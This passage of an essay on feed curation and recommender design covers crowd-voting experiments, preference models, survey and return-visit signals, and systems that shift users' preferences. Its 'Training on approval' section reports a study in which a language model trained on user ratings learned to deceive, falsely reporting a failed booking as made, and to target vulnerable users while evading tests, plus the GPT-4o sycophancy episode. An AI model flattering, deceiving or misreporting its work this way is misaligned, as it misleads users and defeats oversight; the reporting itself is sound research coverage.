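Most of the makers interviewed could see audience figures, such as how often people opened the feed, but generally didn't try to raise them. "I'm not trying to optimize for growth", one said. Nearly all of them work unpaid, so they had little reason to seek a larger audience. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a filter without engagement targets, though people who volunteer to be interviewed about their hobby may care less about growth than other makers do.

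But attention is also a reward. Balduf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the number of likes on people's feeds and their number of followers, though some of those people were presumably already well known. Makers who saw their feed mainly as a service for delivering posts tended to stay motivated while it grew, and one found it hard to keep going without visible momentum. Such a curator may have to either chase the audience or give up.

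Building a community is more tiring. One fandom enthusiast had sent thousands of messages to newcomers explaining how feeds work, with some success, and called it "not a sustainable strategy". When someone like that stops, the greeting and moderation stop too, though the feed's rule stays in place.

Payment for placement is a risk wherever a curator controls something valuable. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (2021) that a place on Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist with 18.5 million followers, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams and at least $116,000 in income. Anyone who controls such places will be offered payment for them, and a listener can't tell from the playlist whether a song is there on merit.

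Open payment is less of a problem than secret payment. The maker of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds personally approves each advertisement, keeps them to about 2 per cent of posts and marks them with a hashtag that readers can mute. If a drug company paid the ward sister in the same way, the nurse could discount or hide the post, but if it secretly paid her to include a favourable study, the nurse would take the study as the sister's honest recommendation.

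### When a crowd chooses

A voting crowd has no single member to bribe or exhaust, but its choices depend heavily on luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 people, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split these participants at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

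The eight worlds produced substantially different hits, so the songs' merits alone did not determine their success. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the group without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Downloads were also more unequal in every world than in the group without counts. Both the differences between worlds and the inequality grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

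In a simple model, two equally good studies start with one vote each, and each new voter picks one with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so luck alone gives an even chance that one study ends up with more than three quarters of the votes. Real voters also respond to quality, which is why the best songs usually survived.

False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking partway through. Most songs then kept their false standing, although the very best eventually recovered.

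A single vote can influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) report an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where people vote on one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A false up-vote made further positive votes 32 per cent more likely and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. A false down-vote made no lasting difference on average. Taylor (2013), a co-author, explains in the summary *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers corrected the down-vote while others joined in, and the two reactions cancelled out.

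That reassuring result about down-votes didn't hold on Reddit itself, where Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test:

| False vote | Effect on a post's final score | Effect on a comment's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +11% | No clear increase |
| Down | −5% | −37% |

The difference may come from how the sites order comments. The earlier site listed comments by time, so a vote could affect only what people thought of a comment. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default displays only the top 200, so an early down-vote can also put a comment where few people will see it. *Good Question!* (2026) makes the same distinction in an experiment with votes on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions. On the nurse's forum, one irritated manager who votes early could bury the post about staffing.

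*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a feed that hides all such numbers, so that people judge each post on its merits. The music experiment suggests this would help. But if the site still puts the most popular posts first, readers can guess the numbers from the order. Random order removes that clue and, according to research that Glenski and Weninger cite, produces the least biased ratings, but it shows people a lot of dull material. The forum could show each new post in a random position for its first hour and then rank it, which would limit how much dull material people see and give every post a fairer start.

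### Judging, arguing with and dropping a curator

Supporters of human curation often say that readers can judge a named person, argue with them and drop them, none of which is easy with a platform's formula. This argument applies well to the ward sister. The nurse knows the sister's career and can guess her blind spots. If a colleague mentions an important paper that never appeared in the feed, the nurse can ask the sister why.

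The defence is weaker on Bluesky. Most feeds don't show the rule behind them, so readers can judge a feed only by its description and its posts, neither of which shows what it leaves out. Some hosting services publish the rules, but spammers can then see exactly which words to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest that feeds show examples of posts they include and exclude, which would help readers judge a feed without revealing its rule.

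Arguing with a feed's maker takes some effort because custom feeds have no built-in channel for complaints. Makers invite comments under a pinned post, by private message or on another service. They receive little feedback but report acting on much of it. One maker of a feed for medical professionals expects posts about the bombing of hospitals to offend some readers, but keeps the posts because they are medically relevant. Followers can consider that reason and then reply to the maker or leave the feed.

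A name also doesn't guarantee that the same person still runs the feed. One maker pointed out that they could sell a feed "and no one would ever know". Another turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Notifying subscribers whenever a feed's owner or rule changes would address much of this.

Bluesky makes it easiest to leave a curator, since a reader can switch feeds and keep the same account and contacts. But the reader still has to find another feed, and one feed maker complained that the app was recommending the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English. In a town with one newspaper, the nurse can drop the editor only by giving up most local news. On the forum, readers have no curator to drop when the votes produce bad results.

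Readers who can choose their curator may choose software over a human. While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You, a feed in which software picks the posts for each reader, became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky.

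## Models that learn what the user prefers

Software that picks posts for each reader usually relies on a learned preference model, which uses the past behaviour or ratings of that reader and others to predict how much the reader will value a post. Readers don't have to describe what they want or know someone with the experience and time to choose for them. But the model's predictions can only be as good as the evidence its designers give it about what people value.

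Designers choose some signals, fit a predictor to past records of them, and use the predictor to score new items. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a typical case. LinkedIn's signals include likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time. Its existing model learned from three weeks of records of posts members had seen, and it now updates daily. LinkedIn then ranks each post by a weighted sum of the predicted actions, as X does.

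These are the main targets that designers can fit a model to:

| Target | What the nurse has to do | Amount of data | What can pass for value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | Nothing extra | A record for every post | Anger, curiosity, a phone left playing |
| Ratings and surveys | Answer a question | Very little | A good mood, or a question that invites a yes |
| Later return visits | Nothing extra | A few records a day | Habit |
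| A written profile | Write it and correct it | A page or so | An ambition the nurse never acts on |

Watch time remains a common measure of interest, even in systems built on language models. *FlexRec* (2026) trains a language model to rank items for different needs. For short videos, it measures the user's interest by watch ratio, the time watched divided by the video's length. If the nurse watches all of a two-minute political row but only half of a ten-minute lecture on wound care, the row scores twice as high.

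### Calibrating clicks with a trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, looked for a way to use plentiful signals without assuming that they show what users value. They studied Twitter's notifications about tweets people might like. Twitter can't observe whether someone values a notification, but a few people press "See less often", and the method assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Milli and colleagues call a trusted signal of this kind an anchor.

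Here is the simplest version, with invented numbers. Suppose people press the button on 10 notifications in 10,000, and half of all notifications are worth having. All ten presses must come from the 5,000 unwanted ones, so an unwanted notification has a 0.2 per cent chance of a press. Now take only the notifications that people retweeted, and suppose they pressed the button on 0.01 per cent of those. Then

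P(valued | retweeted) = 1 − P(press | retweeted) / P(press | unwanted) = 1 − 0.01/0.2 = 0.95

The rare signal can now be used to interpret the common one. But the same calculation fails for clicks, because people often open a notification to find out whether they want it. If they press the button on 0.25 per cent of the notifications they click, the formula gives −0.25, which can't be a probability. Milli and colleagues had this problem when their simplest model gave nearly every behaviour a negative value, which they rounded up to zero.

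They solved this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the person had opened the notification. This required estimating how often people open notifications they value, so they compared notifications sent at random with those a recommender had chosen, assuming that none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones had value. If people open 4 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the chosen ones, they must open 16 per cent of those they value, since 10 is halfway between 4 and 16. Four in five of the chosen notifications they open are then valuable.

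The full model, fitted to three days of Twitter data, estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. Spending a long time in the app was good evidence of value if the person had come in through the notification (0.91), but not if they were already there (0.64), a distinction that a weighted sum would miss.

The nurse has reason to worry about the figure for replies, because she replies to the senator in anger and never presses "See less often". The method assumes that people who open an unwanted notification are equally likely to press the button whatever else they do with it. Someone who argues instead of pressing breaks that assumption, and the model then treats the argument as a sign of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with random notifications has a similar weakness. If the recommender was trained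 to get clicks, its choices will get more clicks than random ones even when people don't value them more.

They reported no engagement figures because they thought a measure of value ought to differ from engagement. They suggested checking their measure against surveys and complaints instead, but didn't do so in the paper. Later evidence from Facebook suggests that rare signals are useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal analysis from 2022, when people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Using negative feedback to predict dislikes nevertheless raised answers to a "worth your time" survey by 3.3 per cent and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent.

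### Asking people directly

Survey answers are another rare signal that designers tend to trust. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop of 18 people from universities, an institute and seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than chronological order does, and that adding other signals can increase this effect. They knew of no clear public evidence at the time that adding surveys does so.

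Meta has since published results from a Facebook Reels survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3 per cent of the matches picked out by Meta's older rules. A model trained on survey answers raised that to 63.2 per cent. Meta reports that in a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent.

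Getting enough answers is difficult. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" According to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and people respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. To stop clicks from outweighing the answers, Li and colleagues give the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranking model. They then train the main model to rank videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't.

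The few viewers who answer may not be typical. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it, and 3 per cent of them answer but only 1 per cent of the rest do. Three quarters of the answers will then be favourable. Kuaishou also asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or half of the video, which excludes those who left at once.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, avoids that filter by using a survey that appears at random, even after videos that people skip. It also gives more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented by age, region, activity or time on the platform. This helps if, for example, younger people answer less often. It can't correct for an irritated nurse closing the survey after a bad shift, because the platform has no record of the irritation.

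The wording of survey questions also matters. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube responded with a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between. A platform can also try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that supports a decision it already wants to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

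### How a survey score becomes an engagement score

Suppose a platform gets one survey answer per thousand views, which is at least ten times Kuaishou's rate. A million views bring a thousand answers, and the platform has to predict the other 999,000. It does so from behaviour:

| What the viewer did | Answers | "Worth my time" | Score given to similar views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed over 30 seconds | 400 | 280 | 70% |
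| Moved on sooner | 600 | 240 | 40% |

The nurse spends two minutes on a thread about the senator and regrets it. The nurse also takes ten seconds to glance at a summary of a wound-care study and save it for the weekend. The model gives the thread 70 per cent and the study 40 per cent. The nurse could object in a survey, but the survey collects one answer per thousand views, so someone who sees 10,500 posts a year can answer only about ten times.

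The algebra shows how complete the relabelling can be. Let E be a post's engagement score and suppose the platform predicts survey answers from E alone, as Ŝ = a + bE. Adding the prediction to the ranking with weight w gives

E + wŜ = wa + (1 + wb)E

If b is positive, this ranks posts in the same order as E does, however large w is. The platform could truthfully announce that survey scores make up most of its ranking without changing anyone's feed.

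Real models use more than one number, so the relabelling is only partial. Meta's survey model takes the main model's engagement predictions as inputs, along with features of the video and the user. It can learn that shares are better evidence of interest than watch time, which probably explains part of the improvement in ratings. It will help least with people whose behaviour is an unusually bad guide to what they value, even though they most need a survey.

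Such predictions can also be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it had done better in some cases. At that level, the predictions accounted for only about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in people's answers. Several platforms found that a single model worked better on some subjects, such as cats, than on others, such as politics. They may need extra surveys on the subjects where the model does badly. The nurse would then get more questions about politics and fewer about cats.

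### Reading value from return visits

People may regret an evening of political rows and still stay to the end, but perhaps they are slower to come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on this idea. They assume that both of Kleinberg and colleagues' systems, the impulsive and the reflective, bring people back to an app. The pull of tempting content fades quickly, while the effect of valuable content lasts. In their model, the rate at which someone opens the app is

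rate = μ + Σ (m·β₁·e^(−β₁s) + v·β₂·e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. Each visit's content has a temptation m and a value v, which equal the numbers of extra visits that the temptation and the value will directly cause. β₁ and β₂ set how fast these two effects fade, and β₁ is larger. μ is the rate at which the person would open the app without either effect.

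Their simulations mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time runs in days, two evenings with invented contents compare like this:

| Evening | m | v | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political rows | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Nursing research | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Each evening causes half an extra visit in total, so counting visits can't separate them, and a count that stops after a day favours the rows. The recommender therefore uses the timing of visits to find the values of m, v and the other quantities that make the observed pattern most likely, then ranks items by v alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method will recover the right values with enough data if the two effects fade at different speeds. If they fade at the same speed, the method can't distinguish temptation from value.

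They tested it only on simulated users, and it needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single user. A nurse who opened the app ten times a day would need 280 years to make that many visits. They suggest pooling the records of similar people, which would help but would bring back the problem of the nurse who differs from them. The proof also assumes that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. An ordinary feed violates that assumption because it adjusts to each visit.

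Habit is a deeper problem. If the nurse opens the app on the bus home every night regardless of what it showed the night before, the visits contain no information about value. And if tempting content created the habit, that content's effect lasts for years, so the model will wrongly count the effect as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, so their model doesn't cover the recovering gambler. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention are correlated on average, and expect their method to be a better guide than engagement. That is plausible for users as a whole, but it gives the gambler little protection.

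Bakhshi and colleagues approach return visits from the other side, by asking people how likely they are to come back to the platform for similar posts. They tested whether answers to this and two other questions helped to predict who would come back the next day:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus stated likelihood of coming back for similar posts | 83.0% |
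| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |

Unsurprisingly, a question about returning predicts returning. The last row shows that "worth your time" added nothing to the prediction of next-day visits, though we would expect it to help if those visits were a good measure of value. One video is a small part of anyone's day, so the result doesn't show that value and retention are unrelated. But a company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts visits will choose the one about its own traffic over the one about the user's time.

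Meta then built the question about returning into its ranking. The model raises a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76 per cent and lowers it if the chance is below 38 per cent. At the lower threshold Meta aimed to be right 60 per cent of the time, so up to two in five demoted videos may be ones the viewer would have welcomed. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 per cent. Users seem to have benefited a little, though Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value.

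### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target, an observation named after the economist Charles Goodhart. This can happen in a feed for several reasons.

Ranking posts by predicted survey answers tends to select the ones the model has overrated. Suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with users' real answers, and the relationship is linear. A post whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will then get real answers that are, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

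There can also be more than one way to reach a target. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session so tempting that people keep coming back on impulse. Return visits, which were informative while nobody was trying to increase them, would then become one more engagement score.

People also change their behavior in response to these systems. A 2019 study of Twitter found users reporting posts to promote themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much any one person's reports count. An anchor like "See less often" works partly because few people know it matters. If the senator's supporters learned that the button could bury stories about the clinic, its clicks could no longer be trusted as a signal.

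### A profile the user can read

All of these models store the nurse's taste as numbers that the nurse can't read, but a language model can store it as text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies, some of which use language models to infer a person's preferences from past behaviour. A profile made this way may just restate the click history in prose, with a line such as "enjoys heated political debate", but the nurse can at least delete that line. Popowski and colleagues use interviews instead, and instruct the model that writes them up to include only what the user explicitly said.

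Language models can also simulate the user's judgements, as they did when Carroll and colleagues trained CTRL-Rec. Other models discount clicks in the user's history that look like accidents or responses to clickbait. This might remove many of the senator-related clicks from the nurse's record, but the model has to guess which clicks the nurse didn't mean, and there is usually nothing to check the guess against.

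*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users check what it infers about their preferences. It starts from a short title, such as "scientific fun facts", which the user marks "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a list of what counts as a match, and the user can add to the list. When a video is a borderline match, Compass asks the user about it in the feed and revises the list based on the answer. It also suggests new preferences, for example when someone dislikes a video after watching several similar ones.

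YouTube's recommender can't take the list as input, so Compass uses engagement to influence what it recommends. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, the extension searches for suitable videos and watches and likes them in a background tab. The nurse's filter would similarly click on nursing research on the nurse's behalf. If the engagement doesn't work, Compass inserts videos into the feed directly.

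Fifteen people tried the system over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had Compass, and seven had a version that left it to them to revise their preferences and restart the adjustment:

| Measure | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |

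There was no significant difference for "Avoid" preferences. One person with the manual version forgot that it existed.

The gap in revisions is large enough to take seriously even with fifteen people, and it addresses the doubt about whether anyone will maintain written requests. Most people will answer a question that appears in front of them. The figures for matching videos need more caution. Participants kept the rest of their YouTube viewing separate, so their ordinary habits had little chance to pull the feed back. A match with a written preference also doesn't show that the preference was worth having.

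### Tests that last long enough

Any of these models can look good for a fortnight. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch, Cunningham and colleagues report, although some also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who go without new changes for months. In two cases the early result was misleading:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality signals from some users' ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
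| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

A two-week test would have favoured clickbait both times. Moehring and colleagues call for year-long holdouts that run continuously. They would require platforms to publish the combined results, let an independent party audit them, and disclose how they measure long-term user value. Disclosing the measure matters as much as running the holdouts, because a year-long test that counts visits will only measure habit more precisely.

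Another option is to ask both groups how they feel about the service, but this requires many users. Even large changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations, which is 6,400 people per group for a difference of 0.05. An independent filter with 1,000 users, 500 in each group, could detect only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or more.

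A small filter can do better by comparing each user with themselves:

1. Every week, it picks five posts at random from the candidate pool, including some it ranked low, and asks the user whether each was worth their time. It hides its own scores and never trains on the answers.
2. It tracks how well its scores predict those answers, and how well they predict clicks. If the first correlation falls while the second rises, the filter is drifting towards engagement.
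3. It keeps a frozen copy of last year's model, mixes a few of that copy's choices into the feed without labels, and compares how users rate the two sets.
4. It asks people who leave why they left, since they will be missing from every later survey.

Rating five posts a week produces 260 ratings a year. For the nurse alone, that would be enough to estimate a correlation only to within about 0.12 either way, which would reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. A hundred users would supply 26,000 ratings and narrow the margin to little more than 0.01. The true margin would be somewhat wider because one person's ratings resemble each other. If users kept answering, the operator would know within a year whether the filter's scores still tracked what people said was worth their time.

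## Models that change the preferences they learn

If a filter's scores match the nurse's ratings better after a year, the model may have improved, or the nurse's preferences may have changed to fit it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a system judged on predicting clicks can do better either by improving its predictions or by ending up with users whose clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls this kind of change, which an algorithm causes in its own future data, auto-induced distributional shift.

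If a system is rewarded for each evening a reader finds satisfying, and can affect what the reader wants, it can get more reward by making the reader easier to please. A reader who wants careful new research on a narrow subject is hard to please every evening, because there may not be any. The system can get more reward by turning them into an angry reader who wants to see a senator humiliated, which is easier to provide. This can happen without anyone intending it, since training reinforces whichever choices brought in more reward.

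Suppose the nurse hardly clicked on hospital finance in March but clicks on it constantly in June. The nurse may have liked the subject all along, and the filter has only now detected it. Or a good article may have persuaded the nurse that budgets decide staffing, which is a real change, but one based on reasons the nurse can examine and reject. Or the filter may have shown the nurse a quarrel about finance every night, because people who get used to such quarrels are easy to keep as users. The click record could look the same in all three cases. Krueger and colleagues are concerned about a system that benefits from changing people's preferences and will use whatever method works. They don't object to people changing their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

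### One evening or many

A minimal example with invented numbers shows the incentive. A filter picks one item for the nurse on each of two evenings. At the start, the nurse values a research summary at 6 and a political row at 3. Showing the summary on the first evening leaves those values unchanged. Showing the row changes them to 1 for a summary and 10 for a row by the next day.

A myopic filter, which optimises one item at a time, shows research on both evenings for a total of 12. A filter that plans over both evenings compares whole sequences and shows two rows instead, because they bring 3 + 10 = 13.

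The nurse's initial dislike offers little protection if the filter plans further ahead. Suppose the first row is worth −25 instead of 3. Starting with it gives the filter 31 less than showing research would, but each later evening gives it 10 instead of 6, so the filter is ahead after eight more evenings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can switch preferences once and can't switch back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a long enough plan will always include the change.

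A myopic system can also do damage, which weakens the apparent case for short horizons. In another of their examples, clickbait earns more than an honest headline today but makes users distrust everything the system shows them afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

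A system can also be less myopic than its designers believe. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the learner 0.5 more on the current turn but reduces its next reward by 1. A learner rewarded only for the current turn should therefore defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. But when they trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the learners often cooperated. No individual learner's reward had changed, but the selection process favoured those that happened to give up reward now for more later.

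The same selection process had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where showing people an article raised their interest in its subject and poorly served users gradually left. Predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further.

Platforms also select among models, using A/B tests. A ranking model may predict only tonight's clicks, but if the team keeps whichever version has the most engaged users after a month, a version that makes people easier to engage has an advantage. This is an analogy, since Krueger and colleagues studied an automated process, not a product team. Still, it suggests that a company can't show its feed is free of the incentive just by pointing out that the ranking model doesn't plan.

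### Whose preference counts

In the two-evening example, the better plan depends on which of the nurse's preferences does the scoring:

| Preference used | Research on both evenings | Rows on both evenings |
|---|---|---|
| The one the nurse starts with | 12 | 6 |
| The one the nurse has on each evening | 12 | 13 |
| The one the nurse ends up with | 12 | 20 |

Most people would probably choose the top row of the table, since the nurse never asked to become angrier. But suppose the choice is between light health tips, worth 6 at first, and lessons in statistics, worth 3. After one lesson the nurse begins to understand the subject, and from then on a lesson is worth 10 and the tips only 1. The numbers are the same as before, but now the filter that sticks to the starting preference seems like the bad one. Carroll and colleagues make this point with the example of a man named Bob, whom a system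 can turn into a conspiracy theorist. A different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome, so a formula that receives only the numbers can't distinguish corruption from education.

The paper examines eight rules for choosing which preferences a system should serve, and each has a serious flaw. Using the starting preference tends to lock people in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it will keep him believing them, and even pull him back if he begins to drift away. The rule can also turn people into someone who rejects the starting preference. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his starting preference would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him at it even though he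 is unhappy.

Scoring a system by the user's final preferences allows it to do anything that leaves the user satisfied. A designer could instead use the preferences people would have developed without the system, but then the system wouldn't help the nurse come to enjoy statistics. Privileging one preference, such as the nurse's reflective preference, only works if somebody can say what that preference is.

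The most cautious of the eight lets the system act only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Suppose an evening without the phone is worth 4 to the nurse under either preference, so doing nothing for two evenings is worth 8. A plan of one evening of research and one row then passes, because it is worth 9 under the starting preference and 11 under the changed one. If an evening without the phone is worth 5, no plan passes and the filter can't show anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule will often forbid everything, but they remain fairly hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

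### Training on approval

Language models trained on their users' approval give some idea of how this could go wrong in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly retrained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to manipulate and deceive them when that earned better ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

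In a further experiment, only some of the simulated users would reward harmful behaviour. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem. Adding safety training along the way had a limited effect, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to behave this way, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such people if they exist, but not how many there are.

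OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On Friday, 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

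The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Because these changes came together, the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

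Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. People in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The Decoder, summarising reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that this version won its A/B tests because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

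In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the model's flattery, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. If flattery also brought people back, measuring over a longer period may not be enough. In the two-evening example, the longer horizon is what makes changing the user worthwhile. But OpenAI's account doesn't establish that GPT‑4o changed what anyone wanted. The model may simply have catered to people's existing liking for agreement.

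Suppose the nurse has a personal assistant that picks ten items each evening, writes a line about each and learns from thumbs-up ratings. It can get more thumbs-ups by finding better items, but also by describing items more enthusiastically, choosing studies that confirm what the nurse already does on the ward, or reporting that there is no new research today when its search failed. The nurse can rate only the studies that appear, so the ratings don't record which ones were left out.

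Such an assistant would also know a great deal about each reader, and that kind of knowledge made targeting possible in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The average rating would still look excellent, and an operator who carefully checked the feeds of 50 random users would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of missing the vulnerable 2 per cent.

### Evidence from deployed recommenders

In simulations, recommenders do learn to exploit the incentive to change users' preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), for example, a standard learning algorithm found a policy that shifted simulated users' tastes in content. Evidence from deployed systems is much less complete.

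Some platforms already reward recommendations for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Pinterest in which a recommended image can get credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, with more distant ones counting for less. Pinterest chose these signals because they predicted that users would return, and now uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications. Kuaishou has tested a system that gives weight to the lasting relationship between a viewer and a video maker. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that, in a trial on a fifth of users in late 2024, the system raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021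 per cent.

Large platforms reward recommendations for what users do later. The resulting gains, like Kuaishou's, could come from finding better videos or from making viewers easier to retain, and we can't tell which from the size of the gain.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed, which it did for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

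Luo and colleagues think many users already liked celebrity videos before the campaign, even though it seems to have given them a new habit. In their account, the recommender had shown these users too few such videos to detect the preference. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender went on to serve more videos of that kind. They support this by tracing how the feeds changed afterwards and how the effect varied with the amount of such content people had seen before. If they are right, the campaign improved the system's estimate of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves. But a week of celebrity clips could also have created some of that taste, and viewing records alone can't rule this out.

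The clearest sign that a deployed feed can change its users comes from X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They did this without X's cooperation. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm had these effects:

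| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations |
| Following at least one conservative account | From 8.0% to 11.7% |
| Party identification and hostility to the other party | No significant effect |

Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people had started following at the algorithm's suggestion and kept following after it was switched off. The feed had slightly changed its users' views and also the data it would use to pick their next posts.

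The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because converted users would be more profitable, or that it planned ahead at all. Political opinions are also not quite the same as tastes in content. Planning systems are in use, and a feed has shifted opinions, but these studies don't show a deployed system shifting people's preferences because that raised its reward.

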